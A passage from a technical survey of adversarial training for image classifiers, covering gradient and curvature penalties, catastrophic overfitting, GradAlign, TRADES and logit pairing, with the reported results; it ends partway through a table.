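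In general, the number of images required for robustness lies between constant multiples of ε²√d / log d and ε²√d, where d is the number of values per image. One image is enough for clean accuracy, however large d is. The lower bound applies to every learning algorithm, because too few images leave θ* so uncertain that the attacker can shift both classes to the same place, where no classifier can tell them apart.

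The theorem does not give the number of training images CIFAR-10 would need, because real images do not follow this model and the constants are unspecified. The result also depends on the type of data. If every value is either 1 or −1, rounding each pixel removes any l-infinity change smaller than 1, and one training image is again enough. This probably helps explain the high scores on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues confirmed that a thresholding layer reduced the data needed on MNIST but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

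### The covering argument

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give a geometric reason why training near a limited number of images might not be enough. Their argument has four premises:

1. The images of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.
2. An attacker can start from any point on that surface, not only from a training image, and move a distance of up to ε. A robust model must therefore be correct throughout a "tube" of radius ε around the surface.
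3. Adversarial training ensures correct labels only inside balls around the training images.
4. With a fixed number of training images, these balls fill a vanishing share of the tube as the number of dimensions outside the surface grows.

The last premise is a theorem for the l2 norm. For a two-dimensional surface of area A in a space of d dimensions, n balls of radius ε fill at most

2πε²n / (dA)

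of the tube. For example, they placed 450 training points on two parallel squares with sides of 20, so that every point on the squares was within a distance of 1 of a training point. In 100 dimensions, balls of radius 1 cover the squares completely but fill at most 3.5% of the tube. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer edge, and a ball reaches the edge only directly above its training point.

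Correct labels inside the balls therefore do not guarantee correct labels in the rest of the tube, though the argument does not prove that a trained network is wrong there. A later paper, *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), states explicitly that adversarial examples will remain if the method behaves arbitrarily outside the balls.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, classified every point in the two-squares experiment correctly under attack, even though the balls around its training points filled just as little of the tube. In a similar setting with k-dimensional surfaces, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a learner guaranteed to be correct only inside the balls needs at least 2 to the power k/2 times as many training points as a nearest-neighbour classifier. For k = 20, that is at least 1,000 times as many.

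PGD-trained networks fell between the two in robustness. On the squares, attacks with budgets below 1 still succeeded, and they became easier as the number of dimensions grew. Increasing the training set from 450 to 6,498 points made the networks more robust, but they remained less robust than the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points.

Real image networks do not behave arbitrarily outside the balls either. A test photograph rarely matches a training photograph to within 8/255 at every pixel, yet Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network resisted the strongest PGD attack on 45.8% of test images. Robust accuracy was much higher on training images, so the protection extends only partly to test images. It is also uncertain whether photographs lie on surfaces as simple as the theorem assumes, or how many dimensions those surfaces have.

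PGD training alone does not cap the model's Lipschitz constant. Such a cap would rule out arbitrary behaviour just outside the perturbation ball, because a label that is correct with a positive margin at the ball's edge would stay correct for some distance beyond it.

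## Penalties on the input gradient and on curvature

PGD training lowers the loss at the worst example an attack can find. When the perturbation budget is small, penalising the size of the input gradient at each training image has almost the same effect and doesn't require an attack. This works less well for larger budgets, because the gradient at an image poorly predicts the loss further away. Later methods therefore penalise changes in the gradient as well.

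### The first-order equivalence

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, started from the min-max objective and replaced the loss near each image with its linear approximation. If g is the input gradient, the worst loss within the budget is then

max ( ℓ(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ ) = ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖*, with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

Here ‖g‖* is the dual norm of g, the largest value that Σ gᵢδᵢ can take when δ has size at most 1 in the norm that limits the attacker. The table shows an image with two pixel values, a gradient of (3, −4) and a budget of 0.1.

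| Norm of the budget | Worst change | Dual norm of g | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.1, −0.1) | l1 norm, 7 | 0.7 |
| l2 | (0.06, −0.08) | l2 norm, 5 | 0.5 |
| l1 | (0, −0.1) | l-infinity norm, 4 | 0.4 |

The change in the first row is the FGSM step. Training on FGSM examples therefore penalises the l1 norm of the input gradient, to first order. This approximation holds only while the loss stays close to linear, unlike the exact result for logistic regression.

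Lyu and colleagues measured robustness only under Gaussian noise, so their experiments don't show whether the penalty resists an attack. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They first showed that an equal mix of clean and adversarial losses, as Goodfellow and colleagues used, amounts to a gradient penalty with weight ε/2. By Bishop's result, small random noise adds a penalty proportional to σ², which shrinks much faster than ε/2 as the perturbations get smaller.

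They then trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial examples or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. At matching strengths, the penalties and the one-step examples gave almost the same clean accuracy and the same vulnerability to a PGD attack. Training on PGD examples gave a similar trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. Penalising the l1 or l2 norm of the gradient made little difference, because the two norms were nearly proportional across the networks.

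The attack's budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, and the linear approximation could be much worse at that distance.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, during training, input gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Flattening the loss at the training images therefore has less effect on new images, much as PGD training works less well on test images than on training images.

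Their theory also predicts that larger images make networks more vulnerable. In a standard network with random starting weights, the l1 norm of the input gradient grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. Enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side should therefore make the norm eight times larger. Trained networks followed the same pattern on enlarged images, although the extra pixels were only copies of their neighbours. Strong enough PGD training removed the effect, but by then clean accuracy had begun to fall.

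### Penalising the gradient directly

Drucker and Le Cun proposed a penalty on the input gradient in the early 1990s to help networks generalise. They called it double backpropagation, because training has to differentiate a quantity that is already a gradient. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested it as a defence. For each image, they minimised

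ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + λ‖g‖₂².

They compared gradient regularization with FGSM training on MNIST, SVHN and notMNIST, a set of small images of letters. The gradient-regularized networks were the most robust to strong FGSM examples transferred from other networks. At perturbation sizes up to 0.3, the size used in FGSM training, the adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better.

The gradient-regularized networks appeared vulnerable to FGSM examples made from their own gradients. These examples also fooled every other network in the comparison, including the adversarially trained ones. On SVHN, a network trained with both the penalty and FGSM examples had the best results against white-box attacks and most transferred attacks, but it still failed on examples transferred from a gradient-regularized network.

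Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that successful multi-step attacks on a gradient-regularized network often turn one digit into a convincing picture of another, so the network's answer is hardly a mistake. They therefore did not use accuracy to judge these attacks. To test their argument, they showed altered images to eleven people. On MNIST, the participants chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the images made against the regularized network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. The difference is in the expected direction, but most of the images made against the regularized network still did not persuade the participants. The study is therefore not a substitute for measuring robust accuracy under a multi-step attack with a fixed budget.

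The penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while FGSM training roughly tripled it.

In *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) combined training on one-step adversarial examples, which to first order penalises the average size of the gradient, with a penalty on the largest gradient in each batch. They call the second penalty Lipschitz regularization because the Lipschitz constant of the loss is the largest size its gradient reaches anywhere. But a batch contains only a few points, so its largest gradient is a lower bound on that constant and cannot be used to certify an image as robust.

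They attacked a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD under the l2 norm. The median distance to an adversarial example was 0.09 after ordinary training, 0.30 after one-step adversarial training and 0.56 with the extra penalty. Clean error was about 4% in each case. The last network also had a layer that squashed its class scores, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. Squashing can also shrink the gradients that PGD relies on.

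### Why a small gradient is not enough

The input gradient describes the loss at one point, but an attacker can move the input anywhere within the perturbation budget. With cross-entropy, a network can also shrink its gradient by becoming more confident, without moving its decision boundaries.

Suppose a single-input model has the score F(x) = 20(x − 0.45), a training point at 0.50 and a budget of 0.10. The logistic loss has a slope of about −5.4 at the training point. Multiplying the score by ten leaves the boundary at 0.45 but shrinks the slope to about −0.009. The first-order formula then predicts that an attacker can raise the loss by only 0.0009, but the loss at 0.40 is about 10, and the model is confidently wrong there.

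Ross and Doshi-Velez saw an extreme case in defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened predictions of a first. On MNIST and notMNIST, the second network's input gradients were usually so small that the computer rounded them to zero, so FGSM left the images unchanged and appeared to fail. But adversarial examples made on other networks still fooled the distilled network.

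Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, also object that small gradients can hinder an attack while the network remains vulnerable. They propose controlling how fast the gradient changes instead.

### Curvature regularization

They described curvature with the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Adding it to the linear approximation gives

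ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr.

In a problem with two classes, the model changes its answer when the loss reaches log 2. Let c be the gap between the loss at x and log 2, and let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the greatest upward curvature in any direction. If the approximation holds, an adversarial change must have an l2 length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 ).

With ‖g‖ = 1 and c = 0.5, this distance is close to 0.5 when the curvature ν is near 0. It falls to 0.25 when ν is 8 and to about 0.17 when ν is 24, although the loss and gradient at the image are the same in all three cases.

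Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces curvature. When they trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network further on adversarial examples, the curvature of the loss around test images fell sharply. With a budget of 4/255, the ordinary network's accuracy was 38.0% under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. The smaller gap between the attacks is consistent with the lower curvature, because one step does almost as much damage as twenty when the loss is nearly linear.

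Low curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training rather than the source of its robustness. To find out, they penalised curvature directly and trained only on clean images. Their method, CURE, minimises

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a vector of length 1 in the FGSM direction and h is the distance between the two points. The difference between the gradients estimates the curvature in that direction. They compared points a finite distance apart because the class scores of a network with max(0, ·) units are linear in small pieces, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The FGSM direction is a sensible choice because the loss usually curves strongly along the gradient.

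FGSM training uses almost the same information as CURE, but a network can do well in it by forming a ripple in the loss around the image that points the attack in the wrong direction. CURE penalises such a ripple if the slope at the second point differs from the slope at the image.

CURE made networks much more robust than ordinary training did, but less robust than PGD training did. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a wide residual network trained with CURE had a clean accuracy of 83.1% and a robust accuracy of 41.4% under 20-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues had reported 87.3% and 45.8% for PGD training. With 100 steps of PGD, CURE's robust accuracy fell only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients fooled the network less often than PGD did. Both results suggest that gradient masking did not account for much of the robustness.

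CURE also required less computation. The penalty takes two backward passes, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied it for only 20 passes through the data, starting from an ordinary trained network. They estimated that a strong training attack takes about ten backward passes per image, and PGD training usually starts from scratch. Most of CURE's robustness came from a smoothness penalty alone, which supports their claim that low curvature helps cause robustness. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from effects a quadratic approximation leaves out or from poorly chosen settings.

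### Local linearity regularization

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, looked for the point within the budget where the linear approximation is worst. Their measure of its error is

γ = max | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − Σ gᵢδᵢ |, with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

No permitted change can therefore raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖* + γ. A gradient penalty applies only to the first term. Suppose the input gradient at an image has an l1 norm of 10 and the l-infinity budget is 8/255. The first term is then 10 × 8/255, or about 0.31. If γ is 0.9, the loss could rise by as much as 1.21.

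If the clean loss is 0.1, the first-order prediction puts the worst loss at 0.41. The correct label would then have a probability of 66% and remain the model's answer. The full bound puts the worst loss at 1.31, which would give the correct label a probability of 27%. Shrinking the gradient to zero would remove only 0.31 from the bound.

Qin and colleagues' training loss penalises both parts:

ℓ(x) + λγ + μ| Σ gᵢδᵢ |,

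where δ is the change at which the linear approximation is worst. They search for it with a few gradient steps, so training uses a lower bound on γ and gives no certificate. They also showed that, for common losses and under an approximation, a small γ by itself forces the gradient term to be small. In practice, keeping the gradient term helped on some datasets, especially ImageNet.

Like PGD training, the method needs an inner search, but it can work with fewer steps. Qin and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples generated with different numbers of steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had a γ of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy, while those trained with four or more had a γ of around 0.1 and about 46% robust accuracy. Penalising γ with only two search steps gave 44.5% robust accuracy.

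However, two-step PGD training can succeed. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) used it to train a robust network at the same budget, with steps half the size of the budget and a different learning-rate schedule. They report better robustness than Qin and colleagues' method achieved with the same number of steps.

Qin and colleagues compared four methods on one wide residual network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They used a smooth activation function because their method requires a smooth loss. The 20-step attack is the weakest in the table. The untargeted attack raises the score of the most likely wrong class, and the multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn.

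| Training | Clean | 20-step | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

PGD training did best under the first two attacks, but its accuracy fell by eight percentage points between the weakest attack and the strongest. Local linearity regularization lost three points and had the highest accuracy under the strongest attack. Qin and colleagues suggest that PGD training may leave some gradient masking. When training was stopped may also have affected the result, since Rice and colleagues later found that early stopping made PGD training about as robust as TRADES.

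On ImageNet, the gain is larger at a small budget, and there is none at a large one. Qin and colleagues evaluated a 152-layer network on 1,000 test images with the untargeted attack.

| Training | Budget | Steps in training | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 4/255 | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| Local linearity | 4/255 | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| PGD | 16/255 | 30 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| Local linearity | 16/255 | 10 | 51.2% | 6.1% |

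Local linearity regularization took 7 hours at 4/255 on 128 of Google's TPU chips, compared with 36 hours for PGD training. The fivefold saving depends on PGD training using 30 steps. On CIFAR-10, going from 4 steps to 16 improved PGD training by only 0.2 percentage points, so a shorter attack might have closed much of the gap in training time. At 16/255, local linearity regularization lost almost 13 points of clean accuracy and gained no robustness. Qin and colleagues question the test at this budget because the altered images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

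### Catastrophic overfitting

If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, FGSM would find the worst example in one step. One-step training can therefore work as long as the loss stays close to linear, but the training itself can suddenly destroy this near-linearity.

Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network trained with FGSM often becomes fairly robust at first, then loses nearly all of its robustness within a single pass through the data. They called this catastrophic overfitting. In robust overfitting, by comparison, robustness declines gradually.

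Andriushchenko and Flammarion studied the collapse in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. They measured gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget of that image. It is 1 when the two gradients always point the same way and near 0 when they are almost perpendicular. The collapse came around the 23rd pass through the data.

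| Measured on test images | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A developer who tested only with FGSM would see the measured robust accuracy double just as the model lost its actual robustness. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the average FGSM loss, so FGSM's single step was finding nearly the worst examples.

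The collapse does not require a deep network, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in one with a single convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small, rapid variations between neighbouring pixels, so even faint random noise switched many units on or off and changed the gradient. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not identify individual filters responsible for the collapse.

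Wong and colleagues' remedy was to start the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. They suggested that the random start works by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples in which every pixel value changed by exactly the full budget, as in FGSM. This removed the variety within the budget, but robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for normal PGD training.

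They proposed that a random start helps because it shortens the average change, and the linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. With Wong and colleagues' settings and a budget of 8/255, the average l2 length equals that of an FGSM step of about 7/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 reached a robust accuracy of 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. With the full step of 8/255, plain FGSM training reached 36.4%. All three networks were trained with early stopping.

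A random start also only moves the problem to larger perturbation budgets. It raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, keeps the full FGSM step and adds a penalty on poor gradient alignment:

ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) + λ( 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ),

where δ is the FGSM change and η is a random change within the budget. This differs from CURE in two ways. The second gradient comes from a random point, and only the angle between the gradients matters, not their lengths. In the earlier single-input model, multiplying the score by ten would not affect this penalty, because the gradients would keep their directions.

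GradAlign's penalty is used alongside adversarial examples in training, whereas CURE's replaces them. It keeps the loss close enough to linear for a one-step attack to find useful examples. On CIFAR-10, it prevented the collapse at every budget tested up to 32/255 and in training runs of up to 200 epochs. FGSM training with GradAlign produced models nearly as robust as those from ten-step PGD training, with the same clean accuracy. Robustness still declined slightly when training continued for too long, so GradAlign does not eliminate robust overfitting.

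GradAlign made FGSM training about three times slower, because the penalty requires double backpropagation. By a rough count, FGSM training takes two pairs of forward and backward passes per image, so adding GradAlign takes about as long as six pairs, the same as PGD training with five steps. GradAlign is considerably faster than ten-step PGD, but has little advantage over a shorter attack that already works.

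Some tasks do not need it at all. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255.

### Recent work on the collapse

Later researchers have looked for earlier warning signs and for remedies that need less computation. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, groups the remedies by strategy, including adding randomness, adjusting the size of the attack step during training, and starting the attack from changes found earlier in training.

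*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that before robustness collapses, a few one-step examples lower the loss instead of raising it, which can serve as a warning sign. The paper proposes penalising changes in these abnormal examples. In its experiments, this prevents the collapse with negligible extra computation, which would remove GradAlign's main disadvantage.

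Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a pattern planted in training data so that a model learns to give a chosen answer whenever the pattern appears. On this account, the network learns to recognise the FGSM change as a trigger, which would explain why its accuracy on FGSM images rises as its robustness disappears. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) focuses instead on features that several classes share, and finds that a network loses almost all of them in the collapse.

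The explanation based on shorter changes also looks incomplete. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes N-FGSM, a 2022 method that prevents the collapse by using stronger noise and not clipping the result. If the FGSM step keeps its full size, adding independent noise without clipping makes the average change longer. Random noise must then help in some other way, perhaps by exposing the network to more of the region around each image.

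## Penalties on changes in the prediction

Gradient and curvature penalties act on the loss, which depends on each image's label. A developer can instead compare the model's predictions for an image and an altered copy, and penalise the difference without using the label. Most of these methods measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two predictions p and q that assign probabilities to the same classes, it is

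KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ log( pₖ / qₖ ).

The divergence is zero when the predictions are equal and positive otherwise.

### Virtual adversarial training and stability training

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, proposed minimising

ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + λ max KL( f(x; θ) ‖ f(x + r; θ) ), with the maximum over all r of l2 length at most ε.

Here f gives the predicted probabilities. A single gradient step from the image cannot find the worst r, because the divergence is smallest at r = 0 and so has zero gradient there. Miyato and colleagues therefore approximate the divergence near the image as ½rᵀHr, where H is its matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. The worst direction is then the one in which the divergence curves most. To estimate this direction, they move a short distance in a random direction, compute the gradient of the divergence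 there, and use that gradient as the new direction. One round was enough in their experiments, and the penalty takes at most three pairs of forward and backward passes.

For logistic regression, the penalty in virtual adversarial training is approximately ½p(1 − p)ε²‖w‖², where p is the predicted probability, w is the weight vector and ε is the length of the change to the input. By Bishop's result, Gaussian noise with σ = ε adds the same penalty. On an MNIST image, that noise is about 28 times as long as the change in virtual adversarial training, which points in the direction that changes the prediction most.

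Miyato and colleagues measured clean error, not robustness. On MNIST, the error was 1.11% with ordinary training, 0.84% with random perturbations, 0.71% with adversarial training under the l2 norm and 0.64% with their method. Because the penalty needs no labels, they could also apply it to unlabelled images. With 100 labelled digits and about 59,000 unlabelled ones, the error was 2.3%, compared with 22.0% for a network trained only on the labelled digits.

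In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) penalised differences between a network's outputs on each image and on a copy with Gaussian noise. Unlike ordinary augmentation, stability training applies the label only to the original image. Zheng and colleagues made this change because ordinary noise augmentation caused underfitting in a network that ranks images by similarity. Ordinary augmentation with σ = 0.2 lowered the network's ranking score from 7,312 to 5,065, whereas stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368.

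Stability training was meant to resist natural distortions. It raised accuracy on heavily compressed ImageNet photographs from 61.1% to 67.9% without lowering clean accuracy. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, also found that it protected against a wider range of unfamiliar distortions than augmentation did. But it gives almost no protection against a deliberate attack. In a later test on CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 94.6% of clean images correctly but only 0.15% under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031.

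### Natural error and boundary error

That test comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, who introduced TRADES. Their method also compares two predictions, but it searches for the altered copy instead of drawing it at random. It starts from a simple identity:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the model misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, so some permitted change alters the answer. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network had a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%, the gap between its clean and robust accuracy.

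An attack on a correctly classified image succeeds exactly when the prediction changes. A developer can therefore reduce boundary error by penalising changes in the prediction. TRADES minimises

ℓ( f(x; θ), y ) + β max ℓ( f(x; θ), f(x′; θ) ), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ. In their experiments, ℓ is the cross-entropy, so the second term equals the KL divergence between the predictions plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. Many implementations use the KL divergence alone. The entropy does not depend on x′, so leaving it out does not change the worst x′.

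For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound holds for all data distributions and models. TRADES provides no certificate, however, because the extension to more classes is heuristic and the bound requires the true maximum, which training can only estimate.

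### A two-class example

Suppose a model gives class A a probability of 0.9 at an image and 0.6 at the worst x′ that the search finds. The divergence is

0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.226.

| | A is correct | B is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the image | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Divergence | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Total with β = 1 | 0.332 | 2.529 |
| Total with β = 6 | 1.463 | 3.660 |

The divergence is the same in both columns, even though the change moves the prediction towards the correct answer when B is correct. In that case, PGD training would instead look for a change that makes B even less likely. TRADES relies on the first term to correct the mistake.

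The weight also affects how cautious the model becomes. A model that gives both classes a probability of 0.5 everywhere has a divergence of zero and a total loss of 0.693. When A is correct, the other model's loss is lower than this at β = 1 (0.332) but higher at β = 6 (1.463). If the second term is cross-entropy instead of divergence, the other model has the lower loss at β = 6 (3.41 against 4.85), because cross-entropy includes an entropy term that penalises uncertainty.

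### The training loop

For each batch, TRADES repeats three steps:

1. Add very faint Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.001, to each image. The search cannot start at the image itself, because the gradient there is zero, as in virtual adversarial training.
2. Take several PGD steps that increase the second term.
3. Keep x′ fixed and update the weights to reduce the sum of both terms.

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues took ten search steps of 0.007 with a budget of 0.031. The weight update in the third step can change both predictions, whereas Miyato and colleagues held the clean prediction fixed. Most of the computation goes into the search, so TRADES takes roughly as long as PGD training with the same number of search steps.

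### Results against PGD training

Zhang and colleagues first varied the weight, using an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD attack.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by another six points and lowered clean accuracy by another five. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy hardly changed, probably because the task is easier.

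They then compared TRADES with earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the wide architecture from Mądry and colleagues' work.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 95.3% | 0.0% |

With β = 1, TRADES was slightly better than PGD training on both measures. With β = 6, its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of PGD training, but its robust accuracy was almost ten points higher. Increasing the attack to 1,000 steps lowered this robust accuracy only from 56.6% to 56.4%, so the result did not depend on stopping the attack early. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, TRADES and PGD training had practically equal robust accuracy, at 96.1% and 96.0%.

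TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels. The average change needed to fool the winning entry was 11.4% larger than for the runner-up. The advantage of TRADES over PGD training is less certain, because Rice and colleagues later matched its robustness by stopping PGD training early.

The second term needs no labels, which may be a more lasting advantage. Developers can apply it to unlabelled images, which are much easier to collect. This is useful because robust training seems to need more data than ordinary training.

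### The failure of adversarial logit pairing

A year before TRADES, Kannan and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty on the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing adds the penalty

λ L( z(x), z(x′) )

to the adversarial training loss, where z gives the logits, L is an l2 loss and x′ is an adversarial copy of x. They reasoned that adversarial training gives an image and its copy the same label, but does not tell the network that these two are more alike than two different photographs of the same class.

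Kannan and colleagues reported that logit pairing raised white-box accuracy on ImageNet from 3.9% to 27.9% at a budget of 16/255. They used attacks of at most ten steps, each meant to produce a chosen wrong class. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6%, and 98.6% of the attacks produced the chosen class. Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

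Engstrom and colleagues pointed to two ways the released model's training differed from PGD training. The loss applied the labels to clean images rather than adversarial ones, and the training attack moved towards a chosen wrong class instead of raising the loss as far as possible. The first difference cannot explain the failure by itself, since TRADES also applies the labels only to clean images. The second is more serious, because if the training attack misses the changes that move the logits most, the penalty does not apply to them. Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images and found that it was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded.

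Engstrom and colleagues had tested only one model. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained networks with and without logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Their strongest attack took 400 larger steps from each of 100 random starts.

| Training on Tiny ImageNet | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Strongest attack |
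|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Pairing only | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Half adversarial images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half adversarial images, pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All adversarial images | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All adversarial images, pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

Without labels on the adversarial images, pairing gave almost no real robustness. Pairing helped when half the training images were adversarial, but training on adversarial images alone was still more robust. Adding pairing to adversarial-only training raised robustness by only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points.

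On MNIST, a network trained with pairing, but without labels on the adversarial images, kept 88.9% accuracy under the strongest attack, about the same as with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, it kept 10.7% at the large budget of 16/255, compared with about 7% for adversarial training. A penalty on changed predictions can work, but only if the search during training finds the input changes that alter the prediction.

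Kannan and colleagues also tested penalties that involved no adversarial examples. One made the logits of randomly paired clean images similar, and another, logit squeezing, kept all logits small. Both seemed to produce robust networks when training also included Gaussian noise. Mosbach and colleagues found that an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing had 70.6% accuracy under a standard PGD attack but only 5.0% under one with larger steps and 10,000 random starts, so most of the apparent robustness was due to gradient masking.

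### Whether accuracy and robustness must conflict

Models trained with TRADES lose clean accuracy as they gain robust accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that such a conflict can be a property of the data, in which case no training method could remove it.

In this model, the label y is 1 or −1. Each input has one strong value, which equals y 95% of the time, and d weak values, each with a mean of ηy and a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak value is almost useless, but the sign of their average gives the correct label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak value from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the accuracy of a classifier that uses this average to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong value is 95% accurate with or without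 the attack.

No classifier can do much better on both measures. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies 1% of inputs. The strong value is wrong for 5% of inputs, so the classifier can misclassify at most a fifth of these and must usually follow the weak values when the two disagree. The attacker then shifts the weak values of the other 95%, which makes these inputs look exactly like inputs from the opposite class whose strong value is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak values and misclassifies at least four-fifths of these inputs, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. More training data does not help, because the argument applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

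Tsipras and colleagues also tested the view that adversarial training is the best possible data augmentation. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, especially on MNIST. As they added images, the benefit shrank and eventually became a loss. They suggest that ordinary networks use patterns that are predictive but easy to alter, and that robust training prevents networks from using them. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) provides some support from ImageNet, where the more accurate of its 18 models tended to be fooled by smaller adversarial changes.

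Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that image datasets do not force this conflict between accuracy and robustness. They measured the l-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class.

| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
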